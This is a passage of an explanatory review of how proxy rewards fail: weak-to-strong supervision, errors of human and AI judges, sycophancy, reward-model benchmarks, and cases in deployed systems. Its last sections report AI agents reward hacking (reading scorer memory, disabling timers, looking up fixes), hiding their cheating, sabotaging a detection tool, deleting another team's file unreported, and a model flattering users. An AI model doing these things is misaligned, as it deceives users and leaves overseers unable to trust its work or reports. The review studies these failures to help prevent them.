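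This is a weak test of the general idea, because the probability of a text mainly reflects how typical it is of the model, and a model asked to check its reasoning might rank its answers better. One round also cannot show how errors accumulate over many rounds. But a model that reviews its own work can be too lenient, apart from any preference for its own style. *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows* (2026) found that systems reviewing their own work gave mostly 4s and 5s even when they had failed, and tended to rationalise serious errors. An evaluator trained by weak-to-strong supervision gave more discriminating ratings, corrected more failures and spoiled fewer correct answers.

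A model's own judgements can still be useful when combined with outside labels. One method that the agents found for Wen and colleagues had a PGR of 0.93. It first searches the strong model's internal activity for a pattern that consistently divides the examples into two groups. This step uses no labels, so it cannot determine which group contains the better answers. The method then makes that choice by picking the option that agrees with most of the weak labels. Later it rewards the model for giving the same verdict when the two answers appear in the opposite order. Most of the information comes from the strong model, but without the weak labels the method could just as well learn the reverse of what the developers want.

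### Alternating competence with values

Kim and colleagues argue that none of these approaches is enough for a system far more capable than people. Sandwiching requires someone who can follow the arguments or divide the task into parts that people can judge. Training a model on its own output can draw out knowledge it already contains but cannot add any, and may make its outputs less varied. A student much stronger than its teacher may copy the teacher, while one only slightly stronger may not yet have learned enough about the difficult task for any labels to draw the ability out.

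Their proposal is to use a series of increasingly capable models and increasingly difficult tasks, with people and several different AI systems as sources of labels. In mathematics, the tasks might run from arithmetic through calculus to the Mordell conjecture, a famous problem that Gerd Faltings solved in 1983, and on to the Riemann Hypothesis. Each stage has four steps:

1. Train the next model on solutions from the previous stage, or on correct answers while people can still supply them.
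2. Test this more competent model in a controlled setting, look for situations in which it behaves harmfully, and work out safe responses with the help of people and earlier models.
3. Train the model on those responses.
4. Measure what it can now do, and widen or narrow the gap to the next model accordingly.

A model's competence is thus never more than one stage ahead of its conformity to values. Kim and colleagues hope that dangerous behaviour will appear while people still have time to correct it and models are still too weak to cause a catastrophe.

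They have not run this procedure, even on a small scale. Their experiments mostly expose weaknesses in the separate methods, and the largest model they trained had 7 billion parameters. In a more encouraging result, a student of 1.5 billion parameters, trained on preferences labelled by a model of 0.5 billion, scored 256 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, while its teacher scored 247. These scores are sums of four percentages. But the same student scored only 228 when trained on the original labels. That score was supposed to be the ceiling, and because it is lower than the teacher's, a PGR would be meaningless. Labels from a model of the student's own size also gave a score of 256, so the result is no evidence that varied sources help.

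The closest test of the step-by-step idea is Burns and colleagues' use of intermediate models, which helped with chess, made little difference on the language tasks and did not improve reward models. Reward models, unlike chess models, have to capture what people value, so the proposal has the least support on the task that matters most. Its second step also assumes that people and earlier models can recognise harmful behaviour in a more capable model. This is less demanding than supervising the final system directly, but every stage still relies on weaker supervisors to judge a stronger model.

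### From known answers to questions no one can check

Experimenters choose questions with known answers so that they can mark the responses, but these questions differ from the ones that matter most. A mathematics problem has one right answer, and a judge can often find the false step. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive or flattering ones when correctness is ambiguous or depends on values. Even in mathematics, they marked only the final answer, so a solution with faulty reasoning could count as a success.

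The models' knowledge may also make the experiments too easy. Burns and colleagues point out that their strong models had been trained on huge amounts of text by people who could do the tasks well, so the weak labels only had to bring out abilities already shown in that text. Nobody has written superhuman answers for future models to train on. A future model may also understand human judges so well that predicting their verdicts, mistakes included, is easier than working out the truth. Imitating a small model's mistakes in the experiments was probably harder than imitating human mistakes would be for such a model.

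Most experiments also pair models that are much closer in ability, and in how they were built, than a person and a superhuman system would be. A 2025 study led by Engels tested four kinds of oversight in games, with supervisors and systems of varying strength. Debate succeeded most often, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

Experimenters also use correct answers to choose their methods, even when the supervisor never sees those answers. Burns and colleagues checked their results against correct answers many times while developing their techniques, though they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks from this process. The agents in Wen and colleagues' study needed a score after every attempt. For a question no one can check, a developer would have to choose a method based on its results on other questions. The agents' methods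 provide the most direct evidence on how well such choices transfer, and their results ranged from excellent in mathematics to no clear gain on a large commercial model.

For these reasons, failures in such experiments generalize more readily than successes. If weak labels recover a tenth of the gap for reward models when student and supervisor are both language models, there is little reason to expect simple training on human labels to do better across a wider gap. If debate keeps a judge accurate on competition mathematics, it has passed a necessary test, but it could still fail on medical advice or research strategy.

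One way to bring the tests closer to the difficult cases is to train models on easy problems and test them on hard ones. In work that Kim and colleagues cite, models trained on mathematics problems from the three lowest levels of difficulty solved some at the highest level. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) suggests using research problems that people solved only after a model's training data ended, so that the model could not have memorised the solutions. Experimenters could train models on various checkable proxies and see which of them led to good work on those problems. They could also ask non-experts to solve the problems with the help of AI agents. Even these tests would cover only problems that somebody eventually solved, and people may never agree on answers to the questions about values that a powerful system would face.

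## Studies of how human and AI judges err

Researchers have checked people, reward models and AI judges by comparing their verdicts with better-informed assessments of the same output. These assessments came from experts, people with more time, computers that ran the code, and the same judges after they learned what happened next. Researchers measure how often a judge is wrong and whether the mistakes favour one kind of output, which matters more once a system trains on the verdicts.

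### How far people agree

Two annotators who never notice any errors will agree perfectly, so raw agreement means little when errors are rare. Researchers usually correct for chance:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

An agreement coefficient that corrects for chance is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), crowdworkers looked for ten kinds of error in text by language models. Their agreement was 0.94 on whether a model had refused a reasonable request, but 0.64 on whether it had stated something false, which takes more effort to check. In *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022), annotators who had passed a qualification test reached 0.53 on whether a summary contained any factual error, and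 0.19 for errors that misrepresented the source text.

The two studies measured agreement with different coefficients, which define chance agreement differently. Suppose annotators mark an error in 5% of answers and give the same verdict on 95% of them. Gwet's AC1, which Hosking and colleagues used, is then 0.94, while Krippendorff's alpha, which the summarisation study used, is 0.47. An agreement figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which coefficient was used.

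Some disagreement reflects taste rather than error. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three annotators to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each of two answers. A widely used reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the question had one correct answer, but at 0.57 when it had several. Adding simulated votes from an AI model to the training data raised the second correlation to 0.63. The test had only 150 examples and used three people's guesses to estimate a population's preferences.

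Annotators can also agree because they make the same mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked programmers whether pieces of code were correct. The programmers' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with each other, but at only 0.49 with whether the code passed all its tests. If their mistakes had been independent, their verdicts would have correlated with each other at about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. Much of their agreement was therefore about something other than correctness, and adding more programmers would not have removed this shared error.

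### Confidence

Hosking and colleagues tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or authoritatively, then had crowdworkers mark factual errors in the answers. They also carefully checked a sample themselves.

| Style of answer | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
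| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers put the three styles in exactly the wrong order. The researchers checked roughly 60 answers in each of five styles, so the true error rates may differ less than the last column suggests. But the crowdworkers' shortfall is large in the lower two rows, and it grows with confidence. The researchers were also testing their own hypothesis, so they were not neutral experts.

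Overall ratings reflect factual errors even less. A separate group of crowdworkers scored answers from 1 to 5 by their own standards. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and false statements and misreadings of the request lowered it much less. Ratings also correlated with assertiveness (0.68), though this may be because better answers sound more assertive.

A judge's first impression on one criterion seems to affect their ratings on others. Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers an answer to a different question from the one asked. The crowdworkers correctly marked it down for relevance, but they also reported more factual errors in it, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the question. Having people look for specific errors before they give an overall score partly remedies this, because their scores then reflect those errors more closely.

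### Flattery

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI system to seek approval in unwanted ways, for example by endorsing a user's false belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 human comparisons that Anthropic had used for training to look for its origin. They had GPT-4 rate each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and used a statistical model to predict people's choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, although no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

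When a user is wrong, a judge may have to choose between a flattering answer and a true one. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote answers that either endorsed or corrected them. The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 preferred the flattering answer to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that came with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the flattering answer 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

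When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to select the best of 4,096 answers from a model instructed to flatter, it chose a flattering answer for about 75% of the hardest misconceptions. A judge that always preferred the truth would have done so for about 25%, because sometimes no truthful answer was available. Telling the reward model that the user wanted the truth reduced the flattery somewhat. Selecting from so many attempts made the test deliberately severe, but optimisation also selects the best of many attempts. Bare corrections may have lost to flattering answers partly because the corrections were short.

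A larger study suggests that people's preference for agreement is weaker and less general than these results imply. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user who is right is correct. They had an AI model grade how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table compares the answers people preferred with those they rejected.

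| Source of comparisons | Preferred answer agrees more | Equally | Preferred answer agrees less | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena, where users vote on rival models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment, with annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Much of the preference for agreement involved true claims. For mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the preference for agreement was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, 3.4 among Anthropic's crowdworkers and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Flattery therefore seems to depend heavily on who the judges are and what the developer asks them to do. Chatbot Arena's voters are often judging answers to their own questions, whereas Community Alignment was designed to study diverse values.

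Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a system on these comparisons. Data that rewards agreement mostly where it is deserved could still teach a system to agree in general, and training can amplify a weak preference. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the updated model flattered users.

### What training on approval does to the judges

Wen and colleagues measured what happens to human judgement after a system trains on approximations of it. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models. One chose between two answers to questions about long texts and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. The first model's reward came from a reward model fitted either to people's verdicts on similar answers or to votes from Chatbot Arena. The second model received a reward when its programs passed the two simplest tests, because the researchers had found that people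 mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to evaluate the outputs, with a bonus for correct verdicts. The readers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the text. The students had ten minutes and could run the code. Neither group knew whether an output was generated before or after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
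|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of outputs that were actually correct hardly changed. In the first row, evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss when choosing between two options. This is more serious than the overoptimisation in experiments with gold reward models, where the decline was visible in an independent score. A developer who relied on these evaluators as a final check would have concluded that training had worked.

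Lack of effort does not explain the result, because the readers used their full three minutes both times and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so the result was not due to a few gullible people. When the researchers based the reward on the correct answers instead, the outputs became more accurate and their errors misled people far less often, so the problem was the reward and not reinforcement learning itself.

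Time pressure during evaluation probably made the problem worse, but it still occurred with the reward model in the first row, which was trained on verdicts from people who had no time limit. The study covers only two tasks and two small models, so its percentages don't apply to current systems. Its evaluators also had no help, such as a debate between models, that might have exposed the errors.

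### Feedback after the consequences

Some outputs are impossible to judge well right away because their value depends on what the user does next. A shopper may like a chatbot's advice on which television to buy, then be disappointed when the television arrives. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared training on immediate feedback with training on feedback that a judge gives after seeing a simulated outcome.

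The chatbot advises customers who want a product with a certain feature but cannot see the specifications. The true utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing, −1 if the purchase lacks the feature, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. If the cheapest 8K television costs $800, buying another 8K model for $1,000 scores 0.8. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters played the customer, simulated the outcome and judged the conversations.

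With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. With feedback after the outcome, both satisfaction and utility rose. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each shop with a chatbot trained on one of the two kinds of feedback.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
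|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings can reveal little about how well a chatbot serves people. In the first row, people were about equally pleased with both chatbots, though one left them worse off on average than if they had bought nothing.

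The method works because the simulated outcome depends on what the customer buys, not on what the chatbot said about it. A false claim about a television's resolution can raise a customer's expectations, but it doesn't change the resolution. The benefit also extended beyond shopping. On a set of tests that check whether a model invents facts, the average score was 0.44 before training. It rose to 0.50 after training on feedback given after the outcome, and fell to 0.43 after training on immediate feedback.

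In the simulated shop, a list of specifications determined whether a purchase was suitable. Medical or career advice has no such list, so a developer would need a model that predicts the consequences of the advice. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in this model give the chatbot no reason to deceive anyone. That seems right, but the errors can still do harm. If the model overestimates a drug's benefits, training will favour recommending the drug, even if the chatbot describes it honestly.

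### Benchmarks for reward models

Developers test reward models on answers of known quality before training a system with them, because training is expensive. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. In most categories, each prompt has one good answer and three bad ones, and the reward model passes if it gives the good one the highest score. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Picking the best of four answers is harder than comparing two. A model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly would pick the best of four only about 73% of the time if its errors were independent (0.9³).

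The benchmark covers factual accuracy, following precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. For the request "Name a colour of the rainbow", for example, a reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer and give the correct colours similar scores. The top reward model in mid-2025, an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on staying on topic but only 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u".

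The answer key may also contain errors. Malik and colleagues had two AI models classify the factual answers as accurate or inaccurate and kept only those on which the two agreed, with spot checks. If both models made the same mistake about an answer, a reward model that judged it correctly would be scored as wrong.

A reward model's benchmark score predicts its performance better in some uses than in others. Malik and colleagues found that scores correlate strongly with the results of best-of-n selection, and *RM-Bench* (2024) found the same for code and mathematics. The correlation is weaker for reinforcement learning. A high-scoring reward model can give poor results if it comes from a different model family than the system it trains, so choosing the top entry on a leaderboard is not enough.

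Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, checked the original RewardBench by training systems with different reward models and letting people compare the results on Chatbot Arena. Among the top reward models, those with higher benchmark scores tended to produce worse systems. Frick and colleagues think part of the problem is that many benchmarks use unrealistic answers with deliberately planted errors. For each of many questions with checkable solutions, they instead drew 32 answers from a single model. These answers resemble each other, as they do in training, and the mistakes are the model's own.

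On pairs of such answers, the best reward model chose the correct one 69% of the time, averaged over five subjects. Several reward models did worse than guessing on programming problems. Some also showed overoptimisation within 32 answers, meaning that the program they picked became less likely to be correct as the number of answers to choose from grew.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

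A reward model that ranks every answer correctly can still train a system poorly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain why in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely in proportion to how far its score exceeds the system's average, so a system learns very little when the answers it usually gives all have nearly the same score.

Suppose a system gives three answers, A, B and C, equally often, and A is better than B, which is better than C. One reward model scores them 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499. It ranks them correctly, but A's score is only 0.001 above the average. Another scores them 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. It wrongly ranks C above B, but A's score is 0.5 above the average, so training initially moves the system towards A 500 times as fast.

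Razin and colleagues measure this separation by the variance of the scores over the system's own answers. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as 1 divided by the cube root of this variance, so a thousandfold lower variance raises the minimum time about tenfold. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the proxy.

Multiplying every score by ten would increase the variance of the scores without changing how the reward model ranks answers, so the experiments put all reward models on a common scale. Even on that scale, a reward model's scores can differ mostly among answers the system never gives, leaving little difference among the answers it does give. The same reward model can therefore be effective for training one system and ineffective for training another.

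To test the theory, Razin and colleagues treated an existing reward model as the true reward and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model against several other reward models.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the system's own answers | Accuracy on answers from a standard dataset | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the system's own answers | 66% | 63% | 0.63 |
| Learned from the standard dataset | 59% | 76% | 0.31 |
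| True reward with its scores pushed closer together | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |
| True reward | 100% | 100% | 0.26 |

Training with the perfectly accurate reward model in the third row raised the true reward more slowly than training with less accurate ones. In the first rounds, one proxy worked better than the true reward. After one round, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the system's own answers. A combination of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. The negative correlation with accuracy is not a general rule, because these results come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers had built to be accurate but to raise the true reward slowly.

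Accuracy still matters because it determines what training leads to. With longer training, the inaccurate proxies stopped improving the true reward sooner, and some began to lower it. In another experiment, which used public reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's own score most, but the model was too inaccurate to improve the true reward as much. High variance helps a developer who has a limited budget and stops training early, but it does not protect against a proxy that favours the wrong answers.

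A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n selection, because only the ranking affects which answer is chosen. This may be why benchmarks that measure ranking predict best-of-n results better than training results.

### AI judges with principles and rubrics

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, made written principles a standard basis for AI judgement. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers using the principles before any comparisons begin. The reward model behind Claude 2 combined human judgements of helpfulness with AI judgements of harmlessness. Developers have since moved towards more detailed rubrics, sometimes written for a single task.

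AI judges can match experts closely when the criteria are precise. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave their AI grader detailed rules and 27 worked examples for recognising inappropriate agreement. On 99 new examples the researchers chose by hand, its verdict matched that of five experts 92.9% of the time. On 299 others, it matched the majority of three of the researchers 92% of the time. Those three had discussed the cases on which they first disagreed, so their verdicts were considered. But they had also helped design the rules, which makes them likely to apply the rules in the same way.

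Accuracy is lower when the judge has to work out the right answer itself. In Frick and colleagues' tests in 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 picked the correct answer out of two 68% of the time, and only 63% on difficult science questions. In mathematics, it scored 86% with one standard set of judging instructions but 63% with another. By mid-2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the correct answer out of four on 89.8% of RewardBench 2's mathematics questions.

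A rubric can also introduce an error its author did not intend. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning flattery. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers picked 20 values that seemed likely to have this effect. For each value, they trained one copy of a 3-billion-parameter model on a rubric that emphasised the value and another copy on a rubric that emphasised its opposite.

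Emphasising each of the 20 values increased inappropriate agreement compared with emphasising its opposite. The average rate was 39.9% with the value emphasised, 36.9% with its opposite, and 37.9% with a neutral rubric. Supportiveness made the largest difference, about six points. Among 20 values chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The effect is modest, and it comes from one small model and values that the researchers selected to find it. But it grew throughout training, from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 3 points after 1,000, when measurements ended.

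AI judges also favour features that no rubric mentions. Kenton and colleagues' judge, for example, favoured long criticisms, although length is a poor guide to correctness. In Frick and colleagues' tests, a baseline that chose answers by length alone was correct 46% of the time on average and 31% of the time in programming.

Kim and colleagues describe self-preference, a judge's bias towards familiar-looking output. This bias is a reason to choose a judge from a different model family than the system. But Malik and colleagues found that training works best when the reward model comes from the same family as the system. A developer could train with a related reward model and check the results with an unrelated judge, though the reward model and judge may still have been trained on much of the same text.

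### Errors that judges share

Language models, reward models and people have different strengths as judges. On RewardBench 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.8% in mathematics and the Skywork reward model 77.6%, but at recognising answers that stayed on topic Gemini scored 80.5% and Skywork 98.4%. People can look things up and draw on experience, but they are slow and miss errors that take work to find. Combining judges helps when they fail on different outputs, but several of their best-documented errors are in the same direction.

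| Error | People | Reward models | AI judges with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring length | Ratings rise with length until answers become repetitive | Summaries doubled in length in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments | Long criticisms persuaded the judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiments |
| Favouring agreement with the user | Preferred answers agree slightly more, especially on Chatbot Arena | Claude 2's reward model often chose flattery over the truth | Rubrics for supportiveness and social harmony rewarded it |
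| Trusting unchecked claims | Crowdworkers missed most factual errors in authoritative answers | A proxy built on Qwen rewarded confident detail, true or invented | Some judges repeated a critic's claims without checking them |

The errors of humans, AI judges and reward models overlap because reward models learn from people's choices and most AI judges have trained on human feedback. Wang and colleagues warn that a reward model learning from an AI judge also inherits the judge's blind spots. The opinions of a panel with one judge of each kind may therefore be much less independent than they seem.

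Suppose three judges each evaluate 80% of outputs correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Now suppose each judge is still right 80% of the time, but all three misjudge the same 10% of outputs and their other errors are independent. The majority is then right only about 87% of the time. Adding more judges who misjudge those same outputs cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 90%.

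Those figures describe a fixed set of outputs. A system trained on the panel's verdicts will produce more of the outputs that fool every judge, because these earn full approval, while the other judges outvote most mistakes made by only one. The shared 10% can then become a much larger fraction of what the system writes. Agreement among the judges would also rise, which would falsely reassure a developer who treats agreement as a sign of quality.

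A judge with different information can help more than another judge with the same information. Running the full set of tests exposed the programs that had fooled the students in Wen and colleagues' study, and the shoppers changed their ratings by more than a point after learning what they had bought. Some criteria don't require a judge. Reward models are bad at judging whether a response follows instructions such as avoiding the letter "u", but a few lines of code can check this exactly. No such check exists for a persuasive answer about a subject that neither the judges nor the user know well, so the developer may have to wait to see its consequences.

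## Observations of systems in use

A system in use leaves records of its effects, such as blood test results, complaints and redone work. Researchers can compare these records with the developers' proxy. The records also only approximate the ideal utility function U, but often more closely than the proxy does.

### Medical costs in place of medical need

Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* describes programmes that US hospitals and insurers run for people with serious chronic illnesses, which mainly offer specially trained nurses and extra primary-care visits. A commercial algorithm helped choose the patients by giving each one a risk score. The programmes were meant for those with the greatest medical need, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Insurers record every cost, and sick people usually cost more.

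*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared an algorithm's health risk scores with the medical records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients at one large hospital. At the score that automatically qualified patients for extra care, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. They also had worse results on measures such as blood pressure and blood sugar.

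The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, so testing it against its own target would not have revealed a problem. The problem was using cost as the target, since Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, largely because they had less access to care.

Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that if the algorithm treated equally sick patients the same, the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new algorithms on the same data with different targets. Among the patients with the highest scores, 14.1% were Black when the target was total cost, compared with 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic illnesses.

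The algorithm's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than White patients. A new target that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

A count of chronic illnesses is still a proxy, because it includes only illnesses that a doctor has diagnosed, and people who see doctors less often get fewer diagnoses. The new target therefore probably still underestimates their need, though by much less than cost does.

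### Engagement in place of what users want

Twitter, now called X, ranks posts by predicted engagement, meaning how likely a user is to like, reply to or share them. The ranking code the company published in spring 2023 multiplied the predicted probability of each action by a weight and added up the results. A like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply therefore got 0.05 points for the like and 0.135 for the reply. The formula subtracted points for reports and other negative feedback, but it gave angry and friendly replies the same weight.

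*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared this ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers collected posts from the personalised feeds of about 800 users, along with the posts those users would have seen in reverse chronological order. The users then rated posts from both feeds.

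Of the political posts the algorithm selected, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Users said the algorithm's political selections made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer them to those in the chronological feed. Across all topics, however, they slightly preferred what the algorithm chose. Engagement was therefore a tolerable proxy for users' preferences on average, but a poor one for political posts.

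Milli and colleagues could not change Twitter's ranking, so they tested an alternative by reordering the posts that users had rated. Ranking by users' stated preferences reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but it could also reinforce echo chambers, where people mostly see their own side's views. The ratings measured what each user wanted from a feed, which differs from what would be good for public debate, so a developer who wants to improve public debate cannot rely on such ratings alone.

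### Approval in place of good advice

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Users soon posted examples publicly. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

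OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning on several weighted reward signals. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The other changes included newer data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

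An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 6 points and a flattering one 5, while users' feedback gives them 5 and 8. If w is the weight on feedback and 1 − w the weight on the main signal, then

honest answer = 6 − w

flattering answer = 5 + 3w

The honest answer scores higher as long as w, the weight on feedback, is below 0.25. If each of three changes moves 10% of the weight to feedback, the honest answer stays ahead after any one or two of them, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points after all three, so testing the changes one at a time would not reveal the reversal.

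OpenAI's tests before the release also failed to stop it. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on releases measured flattery. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reaction, which it later called the wrong decision.

The user trial was a weak check because it measured almost the same thing as the new reward signal. The expert testers' unease was vague and came from few people, but it was the only evidence that did not depend on pleasing users. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

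OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery, let behaviour problems block a release even when the measurements looked good, and give more weight to testers who talk with the model. It also planned to let more users try updates before release. The first three changes address the failure directly. More early users would help only if OpenAI asked them something other than whether they liked the answers.

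### Passing tests in place of doing the task

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs programs to complete a task. Developers often train and evaluate these agents with automated tests, because a computer can run thousands of them for little money. The tests check only part of what the user wants, which is working software, and agents can also find ways to pass them without doing the task.

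METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, described several cases of reward hacking in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, OpenAI's model o3 had to make a program run faster. The model's code searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled a step that the timer needed to measure speed properly. METR found reward hacking in 30% of o3's runs on one set of AI research tasks and in 0.7% on a larger, more varied set. One likely reason for the difference is that agents could read the scoring code in the research tasks.

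CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI, built an AI tool to search the transcripts of its past evaluations for cheating. It found that some agents working on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, had looked up later versions of the software that already contained the fix. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI urges other evaluators to search for such behaviour instead of waiting for it to come to light. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July 2026 that all five models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked.

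Cheating in training may also affect behaviour elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model documents that described ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training process where those methods would work. One method was a command that ended the program before the tests finished and reported success.

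As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing coding exercises. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. Ordinary safety training with human feedback made its conversations look harmless, but some of the harmful behaviour remained when it worked as an agent. The company did not release this model, and the documents gave it knowledge it might not otherwise have used. The study therefore shows that a model can learn such behaviour from production tasks, but it does not measure how often released models have done so.

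When the training prompt told the model that cheating was acceptable on these tasks, it still cheated almost every time, but misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. This is probably because a model that cheats with permission is following instructions, so training does not reward it for breaking them. The approach reduces the effect of a flawed proxy on other behaviour without fixing the proxy itself. Anthropic began using it when training its Claude models.

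Many 2026 models cheat much less often than others. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December, includes a test with 25 staged tasks in which an agent can take a shortcut, such as tampering with the scoring program or crossing a boundary it should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

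| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The differences between models from the same developer suggest that making agents more capable does not inevitably make them cheat on such tasks. Small differences are less informative because the scores are imprecise. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, Faisal gives a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. An average over 25 scenarios can also hide cheating that is concentrated in a few of them. For example, a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%.

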